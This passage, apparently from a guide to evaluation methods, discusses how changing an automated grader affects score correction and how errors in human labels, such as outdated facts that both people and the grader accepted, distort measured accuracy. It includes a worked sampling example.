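Replacing the grader changes the correction as well. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a newer version of a grader isn't reliably better. A new grader is the easiest of the three changes to deal with because, as Fiedler points out, the tester can run it on the answers that people have already checked, without new human work. That works as long as the facts behind the labels haven't changed.

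### Mistakes in the human labels

The correction assumes the human verdicts are correct, and any mistakes in them carry over into the result. People who judge from memory can be as outdated as a model, so checkers need to look up each fact and record the source and the date. In Huang and colleagues' study, even specialists who looked for evidence missed many of the planted errors.

Reviewing the cases where people and the grader disagree, as in an audit, is one way to catch their mistakes. In the example, this means looking at only 24 answers. But like audit-then-score, it misses mistakes that people and the grader share. Suppose 10 of the 144 answers that both accepted are outdated. The true accuracy in the sample is then 69% instead of 74%, and reviewing the 24 disagreements won't reveal any of the 10.

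The tester also needs to carefully recheck some of the 176 answers on which people and the grader agreed. A random sample of 50 would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of the 10 outdated answers.
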